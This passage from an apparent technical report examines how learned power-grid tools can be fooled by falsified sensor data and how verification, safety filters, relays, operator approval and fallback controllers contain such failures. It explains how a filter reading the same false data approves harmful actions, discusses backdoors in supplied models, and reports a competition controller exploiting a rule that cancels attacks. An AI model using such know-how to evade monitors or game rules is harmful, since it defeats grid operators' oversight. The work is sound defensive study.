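The simplest method, interval bounds, carries a lowest and a highest value through each step. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Both are positive, so the ReLU units leave them unchanged. Subtracting the highest difference from the lowest sum gives a lower bound of 0.6 on the output, and subtracting the lowest difference from the highest sum gives an upper bound of 1.4. Because 1.4 is above the limit of 1.3, the method fails to prove that the output stays within the limit.

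But the output can't reach 1.4, because x₁ would have to be 1.1 in the sum and 0.9 in the difference at the same time. A tighter method keeps each step as a formula in the original inputs. Since both units pass their input on unchanged, y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. This proves that the output stays within the limit. A failed proof may therefore mean only that the method was too crude.

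It gets harder when a unit might be either on or off. If the attacker can change each reading by 0.3, the difference x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.1 to 1.1. The tighter method then replaces the second ReLU with a straight line that never lies above it, α(x₁ − x₂), where α can be anything from 0 to 1. This gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) − α(x₁ − x₂)

With α = 0 the bound is 2.1, and with α = 1 it is 1.6, which is the true maximum. CROWN, a widely used family of verification methods, uses lines like these. Its later versions search for the best slopes and, if that isn't enough, split the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off.

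Each split can double the number of cases. *E-Globe* (2026) notes that exact verification is NP-complete even for ReLU networks, so computing time can grow extremely fast with network size. In practice, programs often stop with two bounds on the true worst case. The lower bound is the worst output they have found. The upper bound is the output they have proved impossible to exceed, and it is the only one of the two that can certify a tool.

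### Exact proofs for security classifiers

Mixed-integer optimisation, which solves problems containing yes-or-no variables, can find the exact worst case. For a ReLU unit with input u and output z, it uses a variable r that must be 0 or 1:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ u, z ≤ r·u_max, z ≤ u − (1 − r)·u_min

Here u_min and u_max are bounds on u, which can be calculated with interval arithmetic. The conditions force z to be 0 if r is 0 and to equal u if r is 1. Together, the conditions for all the units describe the network exactly. A solver can then search for the smallest change in the inputs that alters the network's answer, and if it finishes, it has proved that no smaller change will alter it.

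Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) applied this method to power systems in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*. Their networks classify an operating point as safe or unsafe, mostly by whether the grid would survive the loss of a line. They tested four cases, all on simulated grids. For each test point, the solver looked for a way to alter the classification by changing each input by no more than 1% of its range. A conventional calculation then determined whether the new classification was wrong, since changing the inputs can also make a safe grid truly unsafe.

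| Grid and security test | Accuracy | Points with a true adversarial example within 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 buses, simplified flows | 97.8% | 1.3% |
| 162 buses, simplified flows | 99.4% | under 1% |
| 14 buses, full flows and stability | 99.8% | under 1% |
| 162 buses, full flows and uncertain demand | 90.5% | 31.6% |

A change of only 0.1% was enough to make the last classifier get another 4.2% of the test points wrong, on top of the 9.5% it already got wrong. That case was the most realistic of the four because it used the full alternating-current equations on the larger grid, so the good results on simplified flows may not carry over. The 99.8% accuracy on 14 buses is also less impressive than it looks, because only 15 of the 1,500 test points were safe and the network missed three of them.

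A tool can be proved to give the same answer across a range of inputs and still be wrong for some of them. In the 9-bus case, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis started from zero generation and load and computed how far every input could rise before the neural network might stop answering "safe". For one network, the distance was 32.7% of each input's range, but the grid could become unsafe at about 31.7%. The network therefore called some unsafe points safe, even though the proof that its answer wouldn't change was valid.

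*Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) includes the physics in its search for adversarial inputs. It looks for inputs at which a learned power-flow model predicts an acceptable state, such as a voltage within its limit, but the alternating-current equations give a state that violates the limit by at least a chosen amount. Including the physics finds dangerous mistakes more directly, but a search that finds none does not necessarily prove that none exist.

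The guarantee also depends on which inputs the proof considers. On the 162-bus grid with simplified flows, the true distance from zero generation to the nearest safe point was 66.2%. The network provably answered "unsafe" up to 59.4%, or up to 65.2% if the solver considered only inputs in which generation could match demand. Excluding impossible inputs makes sense if no one has tampered with the data. But an attacker who can feed the tool readings that bypass state estimation can violate the power balance, and the 65.2% guarantee wouldn't cover those readings.

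Even these small networks could be too large to verify quickly. The 162-bus classifier with simplified flows had 400 ReLU units, and the solver had not finished after 50 minutes. Removing 80% of the connections and retraining the network cut the solving time to 22 seconds, with negligible loss of accuracy. A developer who wants a proof therefore has to plan for it when designing the network.

### Larger grids and looser bounds

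The largest alternating-current result comes from Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*. They trained networks to approximate optimal power flow on grids of 57 to 793 buses and verified them for all loads between 60% and 100% of nominal. One design predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple formulas then give the line flows and generator outputs. CROWN can handle those formulas, so it can produce a bound for every operating limit.

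They also used the bounds in training. They penalized an upper bound on the network's worst violation anywhere in the permitted range of loads, recalculating it as the network changed. An ordinary penalty applies only to violations in the training examples. Their method resembles adversarial training, except that the penalty comes from a bound on all attacks instead of from particular attacks.

The table shows how far a bus voltage might go beyond its limit, as a fraction of normal voltage.

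| Grid | Proven bound, ordinary training | Proven bound, worst-case training | Worst in 5,000 test cases, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 3.44 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 118 buses | 1.32 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 300 buses | 2.73 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 793 buses | 53.0 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The possible violation of 53 times normal voltage is due more to the looseness of the bound than to the network. Worst-case training made the bounds far more informative, and on the 57-bus grid they proved that no line would exceed its limit. But grids usually keep voltages within a few percent of normal, so a bound of 0.35 is far too loose for operation. The true worst case on the 793-bus grid lies between 0.05 and 0.35, and the search could not narrow that range further within its 300-second limit.

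Accuracy also fell, which the headline figures don't show. On the 793-bus grid, total generation matched total demand to within 1.3%, but at individual buses the predicted state met only 84.9% of active demand on average, compared with 89.5% after ordinary training. The certificate bounds the flows calculated from the predicted voltages. If those voltages don't match the real demand, the real flows will differ and may not stay within those bounds.

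A second design avoids the mismatch by predicting only the generators' settings and leaving the rest to a conventional power-flow solver. Giraud and colleagues proved that on the 118-bus grid its generator voltages would always stay within their limits. They couldn't verify line flows because the solver works by repeated approximation and CROWN can't carry bounds through it. This second design was 40 to 140 times as fast as conventional optimisation, compared with at least 6,780 times for the voltage design.

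Researchers have gone further with the simplified direct-current model. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) bounds how much worse than optimal a learned dispatch can be, on grids that include one with 1,354 buses. Each problem had a six-hour time limit, and wider input ranges were harder to verify. A bound on cost is useful against an attacker who wants to waste money, but it is not a bound on overloads.

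General verification tools are improving, but they still run out of time on some problems. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools, of which α,β-CROWN came first. While preparing one set of problems, the organisers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. After 1,000 seconds per question, about 5% were unresolved overall, and 14% for one network.

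The verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one answer that the judges counted as incorrect or as lacking a required counterexample. The winner had one such answer and 3,164 correct ones, while the worst tool had 955 such answers. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers to limited precision, so an output extremely close to a limit can fall on either side of it depending on the software that runs the network. A utility should therefore leave a margin between the proven bound and the real limit, and could reasonably ask for confirmation from a second verifier.

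### Learned dispatch and line outages

None of Giraud and colleagues' proofs covers the loss of a line, which is the failure that both the N-1 rule and a physical attacker would put to the test. Training a dispatch tool against the worst outage would mean choosing its settings θ to minimise

average over demands d of [ cost(θ, d) + λ · max over outages k of violation(θ, d, k) ]

where λ sets how heavily a violation counts against cost. In the earlier example of two parallel lines, where losing one overloads the other by 20 megawatts, this would push the tool towards sending no more than 100 megawatts across the pair. The difficulty is that every outage changes the network's equations, and a large grid has hundreds or thousands of them to check at every training step.

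Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Optimization Learning*, describes a way to get feasible answers without verifying the whole network. The model's last layers repair or complete its prediction so that the result satisfies the constraints. One application is optimal power flow with security constraints for outages. Because the guarantee comes from the repair step and not the learned part, it would still hold if an attacker found an input that the learned part handled badly, provided that the demand and grid data in the constraints were correct.

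Rahman, Qin and Kekatos (2026), in *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network*, reuse one network, trained with all lines in service, for any single-line outage. Removing a line has the same effect as adding just enough power at its two ends to cancel what it carried. That amount depends on the unknown voltages, so the method guesses the voltages, calculates the added power, runs the network to get new voltages and repeats. The process is certain to settle if each round brings any two guesses closer together:

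‖H(v₁) − H(v₂)‖ ≤ K‖v₁ − v₂‖ with K < 1

H stands for one full round of the calculation. If K is 0.5, the remaining error at least halves with each round. Rahman and colleagues certified the conditions for every outage they tested on a 118-bus grid. The certificate guarantees that the calculation will settle on an answer, and it would settle just as reliably if the demand data were falsified. The evidence that the answer is accurate comes from ordinary tests.

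A search for the worst case can also include the operators' response. Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, studied networks that decide which lines to switch off when there is a risk of wildfire. Computing the best decision exactly takes more than 15 hours on a 118-bus grid, so a fast substitute is attractive. Their attacker chooses the demand and the fire risk on each line to make the network switch off the wrong lines, and their defender then adjusts the generators to keep as many customers supplied as possible:

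max over inputs [ min over generator settings of demand left unserved ]

This always found worse cases than random sampling, for networks with up to almost 10 million adjustable settings. The result is a lower bound on the lost load the network can cause. It may be enough to reject the network, but a low figure wouldn't prove it safe. The measure is well suited to a resilience requirement because it counts the harm left after operators have done what they can.

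### Randomised smoothing

Some forecasting models are far too large for any of these methods. Randomised smoothing needs only the model's outputs, so the size of the model matters less. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on them and takes the most common answer. A small change to the true input barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can't easily change an answer that the model gave for a large majority of them.

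If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer has a probability of at least p (more than one half), no change shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. R is the certified radius, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose σ is 0.05 and all of 10,000 noisy copies give the same answer. Then p is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 3.2, and the radius is 0.16.

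That radius limits the combined size of all the changes, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. The guarantee covers a change of up to 0.16 to a single reading, but if 1,000 readings change equally, it covers only up to 0.005 each. The attack described earlier, which changed 1,000 inputs by 0.05 each, has a combined size of 1.58, about ten times the radius. Adding more noise would extend the guarantee but also obscure the information the model needs.

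The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original model, so the utility has to run the model thousands of times for each decision. That might be acceptable for an hourly forecast but not for a controller that has to respond in milliseconds. Shi and colleagues add that these guarantees may not cover attacks that develop over time. For instance, a slow drift in reported demand can add up to a large change even if each hourly step is tiny.

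### Controllers that are stable by construction

A tool that acts continuously must be safe over time as well as at each moment, because a series of reasonable corrections can overshoot and make voltages swing more and more widely. Engineers usually rule this out with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the desired state and, everywhere else, is positive and falling over time. It is like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

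Some learned controllers satisfy the condition because of how they are built. Suppose the controller at each bus sees only its own voltage error eᵢ and adjusts reactive power, the part of the flow that mainly affects voltage, at the rate −fᵢ(eᵢ). In a simplified linear model of a distribution network, the errors then change at the rate −X f(e), where X describes how reactive power at each bus affects the voltages. Take

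V = ½ eᵀX⁻¹e, which changes at the rate −Σ eᵢ fᵢ(eᵢ)

If fᵢ is positive when the voltage is too high and negative when it is too low, every term in the sum is positive, and V keeps falling until the errors vanish. A function that always increases and passes through zero has this property. A neural network always increases if it has no negative weights and its units are increasing. Training can then shape the response without any risk to stability, so nobody has to verify the finished network.

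The argument assumes that the linear model is close enough to the truth, that X is positive definite (roughly, extra reactive power must raise voltages overall), and that the equipment has capacity to spare. If the controllers act in steps instead of continuously, the slope of each fᵢ must also stay below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of X. Changing how the network is connected changes X, so a slope that used to be safe could become unsafe.

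Stability also doesn't protect against false readings. If an attacker adds a constant 0.1 to a voltage reading, the controller brings the reading to its target of 1.0, which leaves the real voltage at 0.9. The controller has converged, as proved, but the voltage is outside the limits of 0.95 to 1.05 used in the voltage study.

Controllers without this structure need a proof after training. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on checking Lyapunov and similar conditions with a general verifier, though it isn't specific to grids. The systems checked this way are still small. Ladner and colleagues' competition included nine related control tasks, in which a safety condition had to hold for every possible state. The systems in those tasks had two to six state variables, whereas a transmission grid has at least one for nearly every bus.

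### When a certificate doesn't apply

The bound in a certificate has to come from the threat model, and for many attacks in this field that bound would be large. The attacker in the three-bus example changed two readings by 0.3 to hide an overload. A proof for changes of up to 0.1 wouldn't cover that attack, and widening the bound to 0.3 might make the proof impossible, because some readings within that bound would describe a grid that needs a different action. The attacks on stability assessment altered voltages by up to 20%, while the best results for security classifiers are for changes of 1%. A bound on readings also doesn't cover an attacker who cuts a line.

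A certificate also covers only one exact set of network weights. Retraining changes the weights, even if it only adds last month's data, so the old proof no longer applies. A proof that includes the grid's equations also stops applying when operators change the grid, and topology control does this throughout the day. Utilities could automate verification and refuse to release any version that fails. That is realistic if proofs take minutes, but much less so if each change requires six hours of computing for every property.

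Verification can detect a backdoor in a tool bought from a supplier that tests on clean data would miss. A proof covering the whole permitted range of inputs cannot succeed if that range includes the backdoor's trigger and the tool's response to it breaks the stated limit. The utility would need the model's weights to attempt the proof, and a supplier may not want to hand them over.

*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) is more sceptical of verification, arguing that it takes a lot of computation and gives pessimistic results. It also points out that the worst-case performance of learned dispatch is often orders of magnitude worse than the average. It proposes a model that supplies a quality guarantee with each answer, so that the utility can check the answers it actually receives and use a conventional solver when an answer isn't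 good enough.

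## How can the grid stay safe when a tool has been fooled?

Saman Zonouz, a cybersecurity researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, assumes that some attacks on grid software will succeed. His laboratory has tricked AI systems with false data in several studies. According to Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026), he thinks "the right frame is resilience," meaning that the grid should keep running safely even if its AI fails or an attacker compromises it.

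On this view, a designer has to plan what stands between a bad output and physical harm. The table lists six layers.

| Layer | What triggers it | How fast it must act | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on authority | A command outside the permitted set | Before the command leaves | A permitted command does harm |
| Safety filter | A simulation that predicts a broken limit | Within the control step | The simulation starts from false data |
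| Protection relay | Dangerous current or voltage at the equipment | A fraction of a second for a fault | The disconnected line's flow overloads others |
| Human approval | A recommendation | Minutes | The operator accepts bad advice or runs out of time |
| Fallback controller | An alarm, or a prediction of an unsafe state | Milliseconds to minutes | The switch comes too late |
| Load shedding | Low frequency or voltage | Seconds or less | Disconnecting customers makes the problem worse |

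Few tools can use all six. A forecasting tool sends no commands that could be limited, and a controller that acts every few milliseconds can't wait for a person to respond.

### Limiting what the tool may command

The simplest protection is to prevent the tool from issuing dangerous commands. A utility might let a tool rearrange nine substations but not disconnect a power station. It can also limit how often the tool acts. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes such rules in AI4REALNET's 2026 grid-control competition. In each of three regions, a controller may rearrange one substation and switch one line per five-minute step, and must then leave that equipment alone for three steps. Rules like these would slow an attacker who had fooled the controller, giving operators more time to notice before serious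 damage was done.

Designers can also limit when a tool may act. The agent in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) intervenes only when a line exceeds 90% of its limit. It then simulates its preferred actions in order and takes the first one that brings every line below 90%. If none does, it does nothing. The threshold keeps the agent idle most of the time, which limits the harm it can do. But an attacker could keep it idle during a real overload by making the line appear to be at 80%.

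A fixed list of permitted commands can't account for changing conditions on the grid. Opening a particular line may be routine on a quiet night but start a cascade on a winter evening. A safety filter is a separate check that judges a model's action against the current state of the grid, and blocks or corrects it if it would break a physical limit.

### How a filter can approve a harmful action

Most filters for grid controllers simulate the proposed action first. In the simplest form, the filter approves an action if

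reported flow + predicted change ≤ limit

Suppose a line with a limit of 100 megawatts is carrying 95, but falsified data show 80. The tool proposes an action that would add 10 megawatts. The filter's arithmetic is correct, but it uses the same false reading as the tool, so it predicts 90 and approves the action. The actual flow rises to 105.

With an independent reading of 95, the filter would have predicted 105 and blocked the action. A safety margin of 15 megawatts would also have worked, because the filter would then have approved nothing above 85.

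The margin has to be at least as large as the error an attacker can hide. If m is the margin and e the hidden error, an approved action can leave the true flow as high as

limit − m + e

which is within the limit only if m is at least e. Had the attacker reported 70 megawatts instead of 80, the filter would have predicted 80, approved the action despite the margin, and again allowed 105. A margin therefore depends on some other defence, such as a protected meter, to limit how large a lie can go unnoticed.

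Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, work out what a filter should do when an attacker controls so many sensors that nobody can tell which readings are true. They calculate every state that could have produced the measurements and require the action to be safe in all of them. If two meters on the example line read 80 and 95, the filter would have to block the action because 95 might be the true value. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) reports drone tests of a filter built to handle falsified sensor readings. The drone stayed out of unsafe regions although one of its two sensor units was under attack. Neither paper includes tests on a power grid, and Tan and colleagues' results are for linear systems, while power flows on a real grid are nonlinear.

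For the same reason, a second program that reads the same database adds little protection against false data, even if it models the physics well. TenneT's practice of recalculating a tool's proposals in a more detailed simulator has this weakness. An independent check needs its own sensor and communications link, and preferably its own record of which lines are connected.

Attackers can also make a filter too strict. If false data show the line carrying 108 megawatts, a filter that requires less than 100 will reject any action that doesn't remove the supposed overload, even one that would relieve a real overload elsewhere. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller avoids part of this problem by comparing each action with doing nothing, so it can accept an action that helps without fully solving the problem.

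### What a margin costs

The 15-megawatt margin leaves 15% of the line's capacity unused. This costs nothing while the line is lightly loaded. When the line is full, power stations on the far side have to supply those 15 megawatts instead. If their electricity costs €30 more per megawatt-hour, an invented but plausible figure, the margin costs €450 an hour.

Keeping such a margin on every line all year could therefore be very expensive. A utility could instead install independent meters on the few lines that are often congested. It could also widen the margin only when a detector flags the data as suspicious. A false alarm would then take away some capacity for an hour instead of shutting the tool down.

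### What filters have achieved in simulation

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a filter on a simulated 14-bus grid after the forced loss of a line. The filter simulated each proposed action one step ahead. If the action would load any line above 98% of its limit, the filter replaced it with no action. Results were averaged over 20 episodes, each capped at 200 steps.

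| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Learned policy with filter | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with filter | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The filter roughly tripled the learned policy's survival time, but the peak loading still reached 114%. A filter that can only block actions can't relieve an overload the outage has already caused. The two-level policy, in which the learned part chooses more general actions, did much better and rarely needed the filter, so much of the improvement in the last row comes from the policy proposing better actions.

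Malik's filter and policy read the same observations, which were accurate. The same applies to the simulated checks in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* and in Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller. These results are evidence that a filter can catch bad decisions, including ones an attack might cause, but they don't show that it would still catch them if the attacker had also falsified the filter's data.

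The filter did not measurably hurt performance on the 14-bus grid when there was no outage. Survival rose from 164 steps to 188, and the reward rose too. On a larger grid, the learned policy already survived all 200 steps, so the filter could not improve survival. The filter-only version blocked 18.8 actions per episode, and its peak loading was 91%, compared with 88% for the unfiltered policy. But Malik describes that version in one place as the learned policy with a filter and in another as random actions with a filter, so it isn't clear how much of the difference the filter caused.

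A safety filter can reduce performance when the policy keeps proposing actions that the filter rejects. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that this loss is avoidable in principle. If the filter is active during training, the policy can perform as well as one trained with the safety limits in mind. This guarantee applies only after enough training, and only if the filter correctly identifies unsafe actions.

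Preventing unsafe actions sacrifices some efficiency when the most efficient action is unsafe. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) describes this trade-off in simulated distribution networks. Agents without corrections had more freedom to reduce power losses, but they occasionally broke voltage limits. An agent whose unsafe actions humans corrected during training had almost no violations. The paper cautions that the training record includes those corrections, so it doesn't establish that the policy is safe on its own. A utility should likewise count how often a filter intervenes, because the overall record can be good even when the tool is poor.

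A check can make an unreliable component useful. Krame Kadurha and colleagues ran a conventional optimiser by itself on 764 simulated weeks, and it completed 70. Their full controller, which carries out the optimiser's proposals only after simulating them, completed 706. Without the optimiser, the controller completed 631.

Simulating further ahead also helps. The full controller normally simulates two steps, or ten minutes. When an overload persists and the planned action fails in a longer simulation, the controller compares alternatives over eight steps. Without this longer check, it completed 688 weeks instead of 706. The simulations were fast enough for the task: 99% of decisions took less than 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds. These times would be too slow for equipment that has to respond in milliseconds.

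### Protection relays

A protection relay measures current and voltage at the equipment and can disconnect it without a command from the control centre. Because the relay has its own sensors, false data in the control centre don't affect it. It is the most independent of the six layers, as long as an attacker can't change its settings remotely.

But relays exist mainly to protect equipment from faults, and they tolerate moderate overloads so that operators have time to respond. *PRC-023-6*, a North American reliability standard published by Quebec's energy regulator, the Régie de l'énergie, gives several criteria for setting them. Under one, the relay must not operate at or below 150% of the current the line can carry for about four hours. Another sets the threshold at 115% of the line's 15-minute rating. If the example line's four-hour rating were 100 megawatts, a relay set under the first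 criterion would not operate at 105 megawatts, and an operator or another system would have to reduce the flow before the line overheated.

An attacker might try to start a cascade by misleading a controller into overloading several lines in turn, so that relays disconnect them. Simulations reproduce this only roughly. In the AI4REALNET competition, a line disconnects after more than three consecutive five-minute steps above its limit, or immediately if its loading exceeds twice the limit.

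### Can an operator catch a bad recommendation?

Tjhay and colleagues describe a procedure for managing congestion in which the operator receives a recommendation with its predicted effect and the model's confidence. The operator can accept the recommendation, ask for an explanation, or look for another action using conventional power-flow calculations. Overloads often develop slowly enough to allow this, and the operator ideally has a few hours' warning.

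Operator approval works less well when decisions come quickly. In *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), each trial in a simulated control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory took about ten minutes. If a tool made a new recommendation every five minutes, the operator couldn't spend that long on each one and would have to check some superficially or let them through unchecked.

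The trial had one participant, a research engineer with control-room experience, who used a neural network that recommended ways to prevent overloads. He often disregarded its advice, and an operator who does that is protected from the tool's mistakes but gets no benefit from it. He was no faster with the tool, and his heart rate suggested a slightly higher mental load. Part of the problem was that the tool identified places by bus number, while operators know substations by name. Its advice also differed from normal operating practice.

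Professionals can also rely too much on a tool. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested pilots who had to choose an airport. In one scenario, the AI recommended Hanover, which was running out of capacity. Six of the eight pilots who saw the recommendation chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of the eight who had no AI support. The other two pilots who saw the recommendation considered traffic, and both had ignored the AI's recommendations. With so few pilots, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

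Explanations may not help people spot bad advice from an AI tool. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, right or wrong. The explanations didn't improve accuracy beyond what people achieved with just the AI's answer and its confidence. On a grid, an explanation based on falsified data might make a bad recommendation more convincing.

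An operator can catch false data only by finding something that contradicts it. Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019), in *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, studied a two-person crew in a simulated nuclear control room. In some scenarios, the displays falsely showed normal conditions during a loss of coolant. The crew noticed that some indicators didn't respond as they should, and joked that one scenario could be a cyberattack. They followed their written procedures, and the reactor core always had enough cooling.

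Automatic safety systems also acted, so the operators didn't keep the plant safe on their own. The study included only one crew, so it can't show how often others would succeed. But it suggests that people can manage an attack without diagnosing it if they have other sources of information and a procedure that puts safety first.

Procedures can also mislead operators. Andersen et al. (2018), in *Biased decision making in realistic extra-procedural nuclear control room scenarios*, found confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) among nuclear operators. Some also made errors by applying knowledge of their home plant to a simulated plant that worked differently, and the procedures made the problem worse. A grid procedure for suspect data should therefore have operators look for evidence that the tool is wrong, such as by phoning a substation to ask what its local meter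 shows.

Operators also need to be able to run the grid without the tool. In laboratory experiments on supervisory control, people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most highly automated aid, and people relied too much on the aid at every level of automation. CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, warns that less human oversight can weaken understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect the grid. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) notes that GridOptions has only one mode, which keeps the operator in full control. This should preserve more skill than full automation, but only if operators still work out some solutions themselves.

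*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises that test whether people recognise mistakes in AI advice. A utility could run such drills on its training simulator, with some recommendations based on falsified readings. The drills should also include good recommendations, because otherwise an operator who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

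A tool could also alert the operator when it needs help. Van der Sar and colleagues describe a 2021 competition in which agents earned points for warning the operator early enough before the grid failed. They earned more if they identified which of three areas was in trouble, and an attention budget discouraged constant warnings. This may work for problems that the agent can detect, but if false data make the grid look normal, the agent has no reason to raise an alarm.

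### Falling back to a simpler controller

Automatic fallback usually relies on a Simplex architecture, in which a monitor watches a high-performance controller and hands control to a simpler, verified one when the first might cause harm. The safety proof then has to cover only the simple controller and the switch. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this architecture as a complement to design-time checks when complete verification is infeasible.

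*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplex architecture for controlling the voltage of a solar inverter. A neural network had to keep the voltage within 3% of its target. The fallback was a droop controller, a long-established type that adjusts its output in proportion to the deviation it measures.

The switch uses a function h of the microgrid's state. Where h is positive, the droop controller can take over and keep the voltage safe from then on, and in every unsafe state h is negative. Before each action u, the monitor predicts the value of h one step later, ĥ(x, u), and hands over control if

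ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0

where λ(u) is the largest possible error in the prediction. It also hands over if the state is too close to the edge of the range for which that error bound holds.

In a test with a controller that steadily raised the voltage, the system switched to the fallback about three steps, of 3.2 milliseconds each, before the voltage would have left its safe range. The researchers also searched for states in which a small change would make the neural network choose a dangerous action. They tried 100,000 starting states and found 19 such states across three versions of the microgrid. All 19 led to a violation when the neural network acted alone, and none did with the fallback.

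This is good evidence that a fallback can contain a neural network's mistakes. However, the tests apparently started the microgrid in those states, so the monitor's readings were accurate. If an attacker had falsified those readings too, the mathematical guarantee would not have applied.

The fallback was slower. In the simplest version of the microgrid, it took 102 milliseconds on average to bring the voltage to its target, compared with 67.5 for the neural network. A utility might accept that delay for a few seconds but would want to know what it would lose by running on the fallback for days. *PowerZooJax* (2026) reports figures for a simulated distribution network that has batteries, solar panels and flexible loads and is not under attack.

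| Control | Power lost in the lines (MW) | Steps per episode outside tighter voltage limits |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.1974 | 4.91 |
| Conventional droop | 0.2031 | 5.97 |
| None | 0.2052 | 8.73 |

Switching from the learned controller to the conventional one would increase power losses by about 3%. Under the normal voltage limits, all three options had no violations or almost none. A utility could therefore fall back early on a network like this without losing much.

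Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller suggests that simple automation exists for transmission grids, though it may be harder to find. The controller has no learned decision rule, and it completed 189 of 208 test weeks on a 118-bus grid in the AI4REALNET competition. The researchers found no detectable benefit from adding learned parts to earlier versions.

Their controller exploited a rule of the competition, which cancels an attack in a region if one of the lines that might be attacked there is already disconnected. By keeping such lines disconnected, it reduced the number of attacks in the 764-week test from 2,378 to 62. A real attacker would choose another line. With this tactic turned off, the controller still completed 679 of the 764 weeks, compared with 706 when it was on. The lower figure is a fairer measure of how the controller copes with line outages, although it also depends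 on the controller receiving true readings.

A fallback also needs a clear trigger. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) recommend defining the conditions a tool is intended for and switching to the fallback when the tool is outside those conditions. They find that run-time monitoring and human oversight are still weak in power systems and three other fields. Some attacks keep the apparent state within the intended conditions, so a detector of manipulated data can provide a second trigger.

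How control returns to the tool also matters. In Damare and colleagues' tests, the neural network regained control after 7 to 19 steps on average, or up to about 0.06 seconds. Such a quick return seems reasonable after a single bad action, but after a suspected attack the tool should stay off until staff have found the cause. Damare and colleagues also retrained the neural network while the fallback was in control. If the fallback stayed on long enough, retraining removed the weaknesses they had found. During an attack on the sensors, though, retraining this way could add false readings to the training data.

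### Shedding load as a last resort

If the other layers fail, automatic relays can disconnect some customers so that the rest keep power. They normally act when frequency or voltage falls too low, which usually means demand exceeds what the grid can supply. They have to act within seconds, so an operator has no time to approve the decision.

Load shedding doesn't stop every kind of collapse. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, voltages rose too high and generators disconnected one after another. Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected about four seconds after a major loss of generation in Spain. Automatic load shedding operated in both countries but couldn't stop the blackout, because disconnecting customers tends to push voltage even higher. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, called the blackout the first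 of its kind and recommended better monitoring and closer coordination.

A standard load-shedding plan can also worsen the effects of a deliberate attack. In *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids*, Tackett, Francis and colleagues (2025) simulated attackers who cause growing swings in a 14-bus grid by creating artificial feedback between its parts. Disconnecting the customers at bus 6 stopped one attack but made another worse.

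The researchers trained a neural network to predict, from ten seconds of data, which loads would stop the attack if disconnected. Only 23% of the options in the test set would have done so. When the network labelled an option as safe, it was right 95% of the time, so one in 20 of its recommendations would still have failed to restore stability. It found only 68% of the safe options.

The researchers assume that an attacker has compromised at least two points on the grid and that nobody knows which ones, but their neural network relies on readings from across the grid. They didn't test what would happen if the attacker falsified those readings too, so a utility would still need conventional load-shedding relays that measure frequency and voltage locally.

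## How is resilience written down as a requirement and tested?

Margins, filters and fallbacks protect a grid only if they are strong enough for the attack, so a utility has to specify how strong they must be. "The model shall be robust" doesn't do this, because no test result could contradict it. The stability model that Song and colleagues attacked coped well with random noise but badly with deliberately chosen changes. Under a contract with that wording, a supplier and a customer could each cite one of these results and disagree about whether the model was robust, with nothing in the contract to settle it.

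### The parts of a usable requirement

A testable requirement has to state the attacker's access, the size and duration of the change, the physical consequence the utility will tolerate, the time allowed for recovery, and the evidence the supplier must produce.

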